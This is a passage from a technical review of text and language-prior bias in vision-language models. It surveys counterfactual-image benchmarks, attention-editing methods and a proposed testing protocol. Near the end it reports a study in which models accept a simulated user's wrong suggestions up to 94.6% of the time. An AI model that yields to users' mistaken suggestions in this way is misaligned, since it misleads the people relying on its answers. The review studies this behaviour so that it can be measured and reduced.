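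1. **Knowledge:** Given an ordinary picture of the statue, it judges from common sense whether the statue holds a torch or a sword.
2. **Perception:** Given the unusual picture, it judges whether the statue is present and whether an umbrella is.
3. **Commonsense bias:** Given the unusual picture and a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword, it judges both claims again, with instructions to ignore common sense.
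4. **Language prior:** It makes the same judgments from the picture, without the sentence.

To pass a step, the model must accept the true statement and reject the false one. The commonsense-bias step identifies models that fail to contradict common sense even when the text instructs them to. Failure on the final step would be weak evidence of how these models use images. The pipeline score for the language prior counts only items on which the model passed all the earlier steps.

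| Model | Accuracy on the final step, all items | Pipeline score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.9 | 42.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 21.0 | 14.6 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B have the same plain accuracy, but LLaVA scores almost three times as high when each model is scored only on items where it passed the earlier steps. InstructBLIP's score falls under this filter, so many of its correct answers came on items whose earlier steps it had failed, and some were probably luck. LLaVA-1.5-13B passed both the knowledge and commonsense-bias steps on only about a quarter of the items, so its pipeline score of 42.0 describes a small and unrepresentative part of the benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that most attention methods use, failed every knowledge and perception item and has no pipeline score.

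The perception step is also too easy. A model that recognizes the statue but can't make out the sword passes this step, and its failure on the final step then counts as evidence of a language prior. In scenarios about weight, OmniLMM scored 0% on the final step and GPT-4o scored 61%, perhaps because a picture can show weight only indirectly. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew nearly all the pictures, although graduate students checked both and kept 302 scenarios. Lee and colleagues used one fixed prompt for each step and warn that small changes in wording can affect a model's answers.

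### Counting an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ask neutral questions, mostly about counts, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Their 1,392 test images include a dog with five legs, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, and chessboards with a piece missing or replaced. Other tasks use flags, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

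Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the ordinary versions correctly. On the test images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual fact or pattern. Accuracy was 2.12% on images of animals with an extra leg.

The perfect score on ordinary images shows that the models have learned about the subjects, but not that they can count. A model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer without counting them. Some of the failures may come from the difficulty of counting, especially on a 19-by-19 Go board, rather than from the prior. Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models scored 100% on ordinary images and 25% on altered ones. A model that always answered "yes" would also score 100% on the ordinary images, but 0% on the altered ones.

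Two other results are stronger evidence for bias. Removing the background, which for animals left mainly the legs, raised accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of answers matching the prior to 35.12%. With fewer cues to the familiar subject, the models relied less on the prior. Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point at objects, counted legs correctly 90% of the time when it used pointing, so the extra legs are visible enough to count.

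Vo and colleagues also tested where one small model, whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters, loses the information. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 95.3% |
| Classifier after the projector | 91.2% |
| Classifier on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% |
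| The model itself | 49.7% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although its encoder had evidently registered a difference. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. However, the five-legged pictures came from an extra round of AI editing, and the classifier may have partly relied on traces of that editing. The classifier also used vectors averaged over positions, so the leg count may have stayed in the image positions without reaching the position where the model generates the answer. If so, more attention to the image could help. V-FAT has no comparable check of what the encoder detects.

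### When the prompt states the usual fact

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a test that has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the usual answer, and the other two require different answers. Each question follows a general fact that points to the usual answer. For example, the text states that soccer balls are spheres, but one of the images shows a ball shaped like a ring. Because the fact is true in general, the prompt strengthens the language prior without directly misdescribing the image.

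People answered 98.3% of the questions about the 600 unusual images correctly, compared with 70.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66.2% for GPT-4o and 29.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without any image, GPT-4o gave the usual answer 92.3% of the time and never gave the answer that an unusual image required. The text therefore strongly suggests the wrong answer, so a correct one is good evidence that the model used the image.

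Luo and colleagues expected models to do better without the stated fact. LLaVA-1.5-7B did, rising to 37.7%, but GPT-4o fell to 56.0%. The researchers suggest that the fact helps stronger models by clarifying what the question is about. In support of this, removing the fact lowered GPT-4o's rate of giving the usual answer without an image to 71.3%, so the question alone may leave it less clear which word is wanted. The same effect could explain why Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better in V-FAT when a misleading statement named the relevant feature.

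ViLP accepts only one-word answers, and some low scores are due to this format. Cambrian-8B, an open model, scored 8.7% but ignored the one-word instruction in 62% of cases. A manual review of those answers gave an adjusted accuracy of 47.9%. The main results don't show how many wrong answers were trap answers. Image generators made all the pictures, and the benchmark has no separate check that a model can see the unusual feature.

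*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, which pairs original images with altered versions. The main test has 1,469 altered images, covering missing object parts, counts, fashion logos, common objects and brain scans. In the scans, the tumor region comes from a different type of MRI than the surrounding tissue. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five subjects.

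| Model | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, altered images | Trap answers, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% |

Sun and colleagues point out that trap answers far outnumber other errors, and conclude that models follow their priors. Part of this imbalance comes from the format, because the only wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is usually the trap. GPT-5 also missed more than a fifth of the questions about originals, where text and image agree, so text bias can't explain all of its errors.

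PriVE-Bench's main weakness is that its prompts state the usual fact before asking the question, so the main results can't separate the language prior from the influence of the prompt. AI systems generated or edited some of the images, which may leave visible artifacts. A language model that doesn't see the image judges the answers to yes-or-no and open-ended questions.

PriVE-Bench also tests whether showing the model the relevant part of the picture helps. Sun and colleagues supplied either a crop of the altered region or a panel that magnified it. The better of the two raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5, but even the better one lowered accuracy in five of the six open models. Cropping differs from changing attention because it also removes context and changes the scale. Still, the result suggests that an attention method may not get a model to answer from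 the right region just by making that region prominent.

### True, false and irrelevant text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng and colleagues study misleading text paired with mostly ordinary images. They took 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, math problems and webpages, and added three kinds of text to each. Matching text supports the correct answer, corrupted text supports a wrong one, and irrelevant text is unrelated to the question. Matching text matters because a model that ignored all text would do well with corrupted text but miss useful information.

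The text preference ratio covers only the questions that a model answers differently when given the image alone and when given the text alone. Among the cases where the model's answer with both inputs matches one of those two answers, the ratio is the share that match the text-only answer. The table shows results on VQAv2 with corrupted text.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio |
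|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The ratio can miss some of the harm. Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o have almost the same ratio, but Qwen loses 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o loses 8. The ratio excludes answers that match neither the image-only nor the text-only answer, and Qwen apparently gives many of these when the image and text disagree. Both accuracy and the ratio therefore need to be reported.

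Irrelevant text hardly affected LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy stayed at 79.4%, so the damage from corrupted text must come from its content, not just from the extra words in the prompt. Placing the text before the image made Phi-3.5, an open model from Microsoft, follow the text more often.

The amount of bias depends on the task. Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference ratio was 3.0% when it identified a webpage's brand and 70.2% on math problems. Telling the model to focus on the image made little difference, but fine-tuning on 1,000 examples helped a lot. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy with matching text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. A conflict test can therefore show a large improvement when a remedy works, though this remedy changed only the training data, not the attention mechanism.

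GPT-4o, one of the ten models under test, also wrote the matching and corrupted texts. The prompts warned that the text might be wrong, so the results may understate how much models rely on text when they get no warning. *Words or Vision* is also a weak test of language priors, because most of its images show nothing unusual.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In V-FAT, Qwen3-VL-8B did worse in its Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Average accuracy fell from 77.2% to 74.7% on multiple-choice questions and from 60.2% to 57.3% on open-ended ones, and the Visual Robustness Score fell from 0.75 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra steps to justify the misleading prompt or its own expectations.

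The results by level don't support the part of the claim about misleading prompts. The largest drop in accuracy, 4.3 points, was on multiple-choice questions at level 1, where the prompt is neutral. At level 3, where the prompt is misleading, multiple-choice accuracy rose slightly. The two versions were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Other tests give mixed results. On VLind-Bench, asking GPT-4V to think step by step raised its pipeline score from 77.6 to 87.1 but lowered OmniLMM's from 81.4 to 50.8 when it was asked to do the same. The smaller models often gave their answer before the reasoning, so they may not have benefited from it. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with longer reasoning up to a point and then declined, while the share of trap answers kept falling. Harder questions may prompt longer reasoning, so the decline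 doesn't show that thinking longer causes errors.

The evidence on model size conflicts even for the same pair of models. In V-FAT, average multiple-choice accuracy was 75.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 82.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On the images from Vo and colleagues, the larger model was less accurate than the smaller one (13.9% vs. 16.6%) and more often gave answers that matched the usual fact or pattern (67.9% vs. 52.6%). Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorized more associations that can mislead them. Recognizing a strange scene and counting its parts may also depend on different abilities, and a larger model need not improve at both.

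### How strong is text bias in current models?

A model's level of text bias varies from test to test. The table compares results for the same model on different tests that use images contradicting what is usually true.

| Model | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VLind-Bench, final step, all items | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | ViLP, with the stated fact | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | V-FAT, level 1, multiple choice | 80.5% |
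| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | *Vision Language Models Are Biased* | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | V-FAT, level 3, multiple choice | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PriVE-Bench | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | PriVE-Bench | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | *Vision Language Models Are Biased* | 30.7% |

Some of these differences come from the format. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, while a counting question requires an exact number. Even within one benchmark, GPT-5 answered 84.7% of the chess-piece questions correctly but only 4.8% of those about animal legs. A low score on one test therefore doesn't show that a model ignores images in general.

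The newest of these results are from July 2026, when Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*. UML class diagrams use labeled boxes and arrows to show how the parts of a program relate. In an ordinary diagram, an arrow indicates that Dog is a kind of Animal. The conflicting version reverses only that arrow.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary diagrams | Accuracy, reversed arrow |
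|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 models, average of four | 79.0% | 52.6% |

Eight open models lost an average of 33.5 points. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both versions have the same words in the same places and differ only in the arrow. Another set of diagrams replaces the names with initials to test whether a model can read the arrows when it can't guess them from the names.

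GPT-5.4 shows no sign of a language prior on these simple diagrams. When the diagrams had a third box and every arrow was reversed, its accuracy was 86.1% and GPT-5.4 Mini's was 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues interpret these results as a return of the bias, but they compare them with results on ordinary two-box diagrams, so the added complexity could account for some or all of the drop in accuracy.

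## What attention changes do when image and text disagree

If too little attention to the image causes text bias, then shifting attention toward the image on conflict items should turn trap answers into correct ones. Four studies come close to testing this. However, they use their own edits instead of PAI or dual attention, and in two of them the model usually follows the image over the prior even without an edit, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods.

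### Boosting the parts to be counted

*CounterCount* is a set of 554 image pairs. In each pair, one image shows a familiar subject as it usually is, and the other shows it with a different number of one part, such as a parrot with four legs or a car with six wheels. An image generator made the pictures, and people checked every pair. The 16 models tested had to count the part, choosing from four options that included the correct count and the usual one.

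Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models in the test, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The models gave the usual count on 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong count on 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of their errors. If they had chosen among the three wrong options at random, it would have made up a third. The altered images are easy for people. The majority vote of 25 people per image was correct on 97.5% of them.

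In the two models the researchers examined, the counted parts received more attention per token when the answer was correct, 35% more in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% more in Gemma-3-4B. Differences between the images could explain part of this gap. Models incorrectly gave the usual count much more often when the edit had removed a part, such as a leg (64% to 67%), than when it had added one (22% to 36%), and removing a part leaves less to attend to.

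The researchers therefore changed the attention directly. If x is the attention logit of an image token, the edit is

$$x\rightarrow\begin{cases}x+\log\alpha & \text{for tokens on the counted parts}\\ x+\log\beta & \text{for the rest of the image.}\end{cases}$$

Setting α to 2 or 3 doubles or triples the unnormalized attention weight of each token on the counted parts. Unlike PAI's boost, this factor doesn't depend on the level of the logits. Setting β to 1 leaves the rest of the image unedited, and 0 hides it from the edited heads. The edit applies only to the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that best single out the counted parts.

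The method needs the relevant image region as input. A person drew a box around the altered part of each image, and a segmentation model outlined the subject, so that the attention edit could target the area where the box and outline overlapped.

Even so, multiple-choice accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of only 3.3 points across the 14 open models, and open-ended accuracy by 2.7. The multiple-choice gains ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. A gain of 3.3 points means about 18 more correct answers on the 554 images, and is less than a tenth of the drop that the altered images caused.

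These figures are also upper bounds, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model on the same images. Even if every setting only shifted accuracy at random, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 12 independent settings would gain about 1.6 points on average. For the same reason, the improvement in all 14 models is weak evidence that the method works. The researchers also include no control that boosts a wrong region equally strongly, and they report no scores for the edited models on ordinary images.

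Three simpler interventions did at least as well on the multiple-choice questions, although the reasoning test covered only four models.

| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered images | Share of trap answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention edit, best of 12 settings | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |
| Warning in the prompt that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
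| Reasoning before the answer | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |

A short warning in the prompt helped slightly more than the attention edit, and it needs no boxes or access to the model's internals. It still left the models at 53.8%.

### How a picture can trigger the prior

The researchers also replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy and the share of trap answers hardly changed. Recognizing the parrot in the picture was apparently enough for a model to recall the usual number of legs. The blurring result fits this explanation, since blurring makes the subject harder to recognize.

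This is a problem for PAI, which is based on the expectation that a model will rely less on its language prior as it attends more to the image. In a photograph of a five-legged dog, most of the image tokens on the animal show its head, fur and tail, which identify it as a dog. Raising attention to the whole image strengthens those tokens as well as the ones that show the extra leg.

Suppose the legs receive 2% of the attention, the rest of the image 18% and the text 80%. The table shows the effect of tripling the unnormalized weights of either the whole image or only the legs.

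| Tokens | Before | Whole image tripled | Only the legs tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 2.0% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Rest of the image | 18.0% | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Text | 80.0% | 57.1% | 76.9% |

The uniform boost more than doubles the attention to the legs, but the rest of the image still gets nine times as much as the legs do. The boost also takes over a quarter of the text's attention, including some from the question, which specifies what to count. The targeted boost changes the balance of attention within the image and takes little from the text. PAI's boost isn't quite uniform, but it doesn't target the relevant tokens.

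### Right region, wrong region, whole image

*InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) compared targeted and untargeted boosts, and included the wrong-region control that *CounterCount* lacks. It used V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, with boxes marking the relevant objects. V\* can show whether extra attention helps a model find evidence, but not whether it helps the model overcome a prior, because V\* is not a conflict test.

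One of their experiments appended copies of image tokens that Qwen2.5-VL-7B already had in its input. If all copies of a token get the same logit x, then m copies plus the original have a combined unnormalized weight of

$$(m+1)\,e^{x}=e^{x+\log(m+1)}.$$

Copying is therefore close to adding log(m + 1) to the token's logit, and Wu and colleagues also tried adding this term directly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four limits on the number of image tokens. Each question accounts for about half a percentage point.

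| Image tokens | Accuracy before | Relevant region copied | Whole image copied | Another region copied | Relevant region's logits raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.8% | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| 1,024 | 70.7% | +4.7 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +6.3 |
| 2,048 | 68.6% | +4.2 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +5.8 |
| Up to 16,384 | 79.1% | +3.7 | −1.0 | −2.1 | +4.2 |

The whole-image condition added as many token copies as the relevant-region condition but spread them over the entire picture. This made little difference, while concentrating the copies on the relevant region helped at every limit. The comparison shows that where the attention goes matters more than how much the image gets in total, though it doesn't rule out a benefit from a much stronger uniform boost.

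The complete InCue method finds the region automatically. It scores each image token by multiplying the attention the token receives from the text by how sensitive the model's uncertainty is to a small change in that token. It then finds the window, half as wide and half as high as the image, where these scores are highest, and gives the tokens inside it extra weight in a target map. Over six steps, it adjusts the image tokens' vectors to move attention toward the target map, which it recomputes at each step.

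With 576 image tokens, this raised accuracy from 61.3% to 64.4%. (The starting figure differs from the table because the calculations used higher numerical precision.) When Wu and colleagues used the true box as the target, accuracy rose to up to 66.5%. When they shuffled the positions in that target, accuracy stayed between 60.7% and 61.8%, so moving attention to the wrong places did not help.

They also checked that the improved model was using the object. After the six steps, they replaced the image tokens in the true box, about four on average, with the mean of the other image tokens. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 37.7%. Replacing as many tokens elsewhere changed no correct answer. A similar check on conflict items would help separate answers that depend on the evidence from answers that merely changed.

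Even with a good target, a crude edit can lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues added InCue's first target directly to the attention logits in 12 settings. Only four did better than the unedited model, and the worst lowered accuracy by 22.5 points.

### Strengthening and weakening heads

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, choose attention heads rather than image regions, which *CounterCount* and InCue choose. They showed models strange pictures, each with an unfinished sentence. For example, a picture of a wolf howling at the sun came with "The wolf is howling at the". The picture suggests "sun", but the model's prior knowledge suggests "moon". GPT-4o wrote the sentences and lists of possible endings.

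They tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 436 such items and Gemma3-12B on 432. With the picture present, LLaVA-NeXT gave the usual word a higher score than the picture's word on only 27% of items. The model therefore usually favored the image, unlike in *CounterCount*.

To find the heads involved, they converted each head's output into scores for the two words. They selected the 20 heads that most favored the picture's word (image heads) and the 20 that most favored the usual word (prior heads). Both kinds were concentrated in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image heads gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the prior heads and 22% for the average head.

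The edit changes attention weights after softmax, at the position that produces the next word. It multiplies the weights on the image in the image heads by 1 − λ and the weights on the text in the prior heads by 1 + λ. A positive λ favors the prior, and a negative λ favors the image.

In LLaVA-NeXT, the edit in one direction raised the share of items on which the usual word won from 27% to 74%, and the edit in the other direction lowered it to 16%. In Gemma3, the share rose to 83%. The paper gives the Gemma3 baseline as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Applying the same edit to 100 random heads had no substantial effect. Random heads from the last layers would have been a stricter control, since most heads in a random sample lie in earlier layers.

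The rise to 74% is less impressive than it looks. Ortu and colleagues used strengths of up to 3, and at λ = 3 the image weights are multiplied by −2, so the image heads subtract what they read from the image instead of ignoring it. The score also compares only two words. At that strength, the usual word's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3 to 31, so "moon" could score higher than "sun" while the model wrote a different word from either.

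The fall from 27% to 16% shows that editing a few heads can reduce text bias by moving answers toward the image. Extra image attention may not be the cause, because the same edit also changed how the prior heads processed the text.

Ortu and colleagues also tested the image heads on 1,000 POPE questions. Removing all image attention from these heads at the final position left LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy at 87%, while removing the picture lowered it to 50%. They conclude that the heads specialize in conflicts. The POPE edit was weaker than the strongest conflict edit and did not change the prior heads, so the difference between the POPE and conflict results may be smaller than it seems. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a POPE score measures how a model handles conflicts.

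### When the image wrongly wins

Visual-Counterfact consists of 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used it in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* to study the reverse of text bias. They showed models the blue strawberry and asked what color a strawberry usually is, so the correct answer was "red" and the image was a distraction.

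Five models from three families often answered with the color shown in the picture. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, they got at least 86% right, so there is little text bias to correct on these items. Color may be easier than counting because it covers the whole object, whereas an extra leg is a small part of the picture.

To find the heads that matter, Lietzow and colleagues ran each model twice on the same picture, once with each question, and copied one head's output from one run into the other. They called a head "promoting" if the copied output tended to move the answer toward that of the run it came from. Each model had 8 to 24 such heads, mostly in the second half of the network. They then set the output of all these heads to zero at the final position, testing only items on which the model had answered both questions correctly (73 to 212 per model).

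| Model | Correct on "usually" questions, recolored image | Usual-color answers that flipped | Picture-color answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "blue" to both questions. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a model answers from the image by default and needs a small group of heads to answer from its prior. As a rough control, they removed a second group of heads, which had opposed the copied answer. This flipped 0.5% to 19.2% of the usual-color answers, but the second group was smaller than the first in every model, and they did not compare the results with removing random heads.

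The pattern held on a varied set of strange pictures, but the effects were smaller. Removing the promoting heads flipped 38% to 59% of the answers based on the prior and 4% to 14% of those based on the image. These figures come from only 17 to 33 items per model.

The promoting heads may carry the instruction to give the usual color rather than the prior itself. A model that failed to process the word "usually" would also name the color in the picture, and Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't fully separate the two explanations. When they kept the question fixed and varied the picture instead, they selected a partly different set of heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing these heads flipped 40.6% of the picture-color answers and 1.4% of the usual-color ones. Reading the color from the picture therefore also depends on particular heads, at least in that model, so "default"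 is too strong a word for it.

Switching off the promoting heads would be a poor remedy for text bias in any case, because the model would then tell a user who asked about strawberries in general that they are blue. A useful remedy has to make the model answer from the image when the question is about the image, and from its knowledge otherwise.

### How much attention explains

The edits support the claim that too little attention to the relevant part of the image causes some errors, since raising attention there corrects them and raising it elsewhere does not. The evidence is good on V\* but weaker on conflict items, where *CounterCount* did not test the effect of raising attention to the wrong region. None of these results shows that the errors occur because the image as a whole gets too small a share of the attention.

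Some errors remain even when attention is already in the right place. Wu and colleagues give examples of V\* questions that InCue still got wrong after strengthening attention. They say that in two of them the model defaulted to red for a fire hydrant and white for a tablecloth. In others, the model began with a confident wrong answer. The edit raised the correct option's score relative to the wrong one by as much as 2.09, but not enough to change the answer.

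These are selected examples, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often a model answers from a prior like this. The encoder could also have lost the color of a very small hydrant, which they list as a separate cause of failure. If the color did reach the language model, the examples show that a model can attend to an object and still report its usual color.

The PaliGemma results are another reason not to equate attention to the image with reliance on it. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified put a 0.19 to 0.24 higher share of their attention on the image when the question was about the picture than when it was about the usual color. In PaliGemma, that share stayed between 0.5 and 0.9 for both questions, yet the heads were just as important to the answer. They evidently took different information from the same tokens, so an edit that only moves attention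 toward the image has little to correct in PaliGemma.

The feed-forward networks also contribute. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the three feed-forward layers that promoted the prior flipped 74.0% of the usual-color answers, compared with 84.9% for the heads. The effect was much weaker in the other models, and Ortu and colleagues saw only marginal changes when they edited the last three feed-forward layers in their models. How much an attention edit can achieve therefore depends on the model.

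### Training on the words that need the image

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, leave attention alone and change what the model learns from. They object that raising image attention often has too broad an effect and amplifies irrelevant regions, while dual attention requires a new architecture. Their method measures how much the image helps a model predict each training answer. For a question Q, an image I and an answer A, the visual information gain is

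$$\text{VIG}=\mathcal{L}(A\mid Q)-\mathcal{L}(A\mid Q,I),$$

where each term is the model's average loss per answer token. To get the first term, they replace the image with a blurred version. The formula has the same form as the gap in the proof by Ahmed and colleagues, but it applies to a single example and a real model instead of an average over ideal ones.

Suppose the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 from the question alone and 0.95 with a picture of an ordinary banana. The gain for "yellow" is log(0.95/0.90), or 0.05. If a picture of a blue banana raises the probability of "blue" from 0.01 to 0.60, the gain is 4.1. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, Lee and Hwang found gains of 6.08 for "black" and 5.10 for "standing" but only 0.03 for "a". The gain can also be negative. An answer describing a white cat scored 0.92 with a matching photograph and −0.52 with a photograph of a dog.

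Training then uses only the examples with the highest gain, and within them only the words whose gain passes the same threshold. The model still processes the full answer, but the other words don't contribute to the loss. Lee and Hwang report that this reduces language bias and improves performance compared with training on the full data.

This addresses a cause that attention edits leave in place, because training no longer rewards the model for words it could have guessed from the text. But the method can only select from the examples already in a dataset. If nearly every banana in the data is yellow, the method removes practice at guessing "yellow", but the model still has few blue bananas to learn from.

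## How to test a claimed reduction in text bias

A paper that claims to reduce text bias may show that attention moved toward the image, that answers depend more on the image, or that the model is right more often when the text is misleading. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. The test below combines several parts, most of which come from published studies, but no single study uses them all.

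### What each claim needs

Reporting the share of attention on the image in the edited heads and layers, before and after the edit, is enough to show that attention moved. For PAI and dual attention, this result follows almost directly from the formula, so it is weak evidence about the answers. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-8B still attend to a bowl in late layers, even though editing the visual information there has little effect on the output.

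To show that answers depend more on the image, a tester has to change the image and keep everything else fixed. The most direct way is to swap the yellow banana for a blue one and count how often the answer changes from "yellow" to "blue". A cruder way is to replace the picture with a black rectangle. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, measure how far this shifts the model's probabilities for the next token y:

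$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_y P(y\mid\text{image})\,\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{image})}{P(y\mid\text{black})}.$$

They average this over the 30% of answer positions where it is largest. A high value shows that the model's answers depend on the image, but not that they are correct. For example, if a model answers "green" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the black rectangle, its answers change with the image but both are wrong.

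Supporting the third claim requires measuring accuracy and the share of trap answers on conflict items, and showing that the model can see the relevant feature. This claim matters most to users, but it is also the easiest to satisfy with a method that does harm elsewhere.

### One item in every condition

Each item should appear in all the conditions below. The question is "What color is the banana?" in every condition except the perception check, where the question is about the color of the visible patch.

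| Condition | Image | Added text | Correct answer | Trap answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, neutral | Yellow banana | None | Yellow | None |
| Ordinary, misleading | Yellow banana | "This banana is blue." | Yellow | Blue |
| Counterfactual, neutral | Blue banana | None | Blue | Yellow |
| Counterfactual, misleading | Blue banana | "This banana is yellow." | Blue | Yellow |
| Perception check | Blue banana, covered except for a patch of peel | None | Blue | None |
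| No image | None | None | Cannot tell | Yellow |
| Text is right | Blue banana, in black and white | "This banana is blue." | Blue | Yellow |

The top four rows cover every combination of the two sources of text bias. Comparing the two yellow-banana rows shows the effect of a false statement when the language prior supports the right answer. V-FAT lacks this comparison. Comparing the two blue-banana rows shows the additional effect of a statement when the prior is already wrong.

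The perception check has to test the unusual feature itself, which the check in VLind-Bench does not do. Here, keeping the patch at its original size and position avoids making the color easier to see by enlarging it, and hiding the banana's shape leaves less to trigger the prior. If the unedited model fails the check, a wrong answer on the full picture isn't good evidence of text bias. The tester should use the unedited model to choose the items, then test both the edited and unedited models on them. If the items are filtered separately for each model, the two scores come from different sets of questions. The paper should also report results on all items, in case the edit improves perception.

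The no-image run shows what the model guesses from the question. It is hard to score because the model may refuse, guess, or describe a picture that isn't there. Hong and Quan originally detected refusals by comparing the likelihood of the model's reply with that of stock sentences such as "The image is completely black." The model's own reply was more likely in 6,827 of 6,828 cases, even when it was a refusal, so early versions of the paper counted many refusals as invented answers. The corrected version classifies the replies themselves and finds large differences between models. On black images, the Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave a substantive answer in 72%.

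In the last row, the tester makes the black-and-white picture from the photograph of the blue banana, so the sentence is true but the picture no longer shows the color. The same sentence is false in the second row. A good model has to accept it in the last row and reject it in the second, and only the image shows which response is correct.

After altering test questions, people should check that each one still has its intended answer. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, damaged the text, images and audio of multiple-choice questions and asked annotators whether the original answer was still defensible. The annotators judged it defensible for 99.3% of the clean questions they audited, but for only 88.5% of the questions with the strongest combined damage to text and image.

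### Why some items need text that is right

A model can score 100% on the misleading items without having learned when to use the text. If a method makes the model reject every statement in the prompt, it will get all of these items right as long as it sees colors well. But on the black-and-white banana, it will reject the only evidence about the color and answer "yellow" or "gray". A model that always copies the prompt hasn't learned when to use the text either, since it gets the banana right but the misleading items wrong.

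Real methods come close to the first of these. In *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) had models answer multiple-choice questions about images. A simulated user then urged the model to choose a wrong answer if it had been right, or suggested the right answer if it had been wrong. One of their remedies applies PAI's formula to the image logits in chosen layers, with α = 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5. The table gives their LLaVA-1.5 results in percent. The last column is the acceptance rate for right suggestions minus the rate for wrong ones.

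| Version | First answer correct | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| Image attention raised, layers 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 | −26.4 |
| Image attention raised, layers 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 84.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | −3.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 16.7 |

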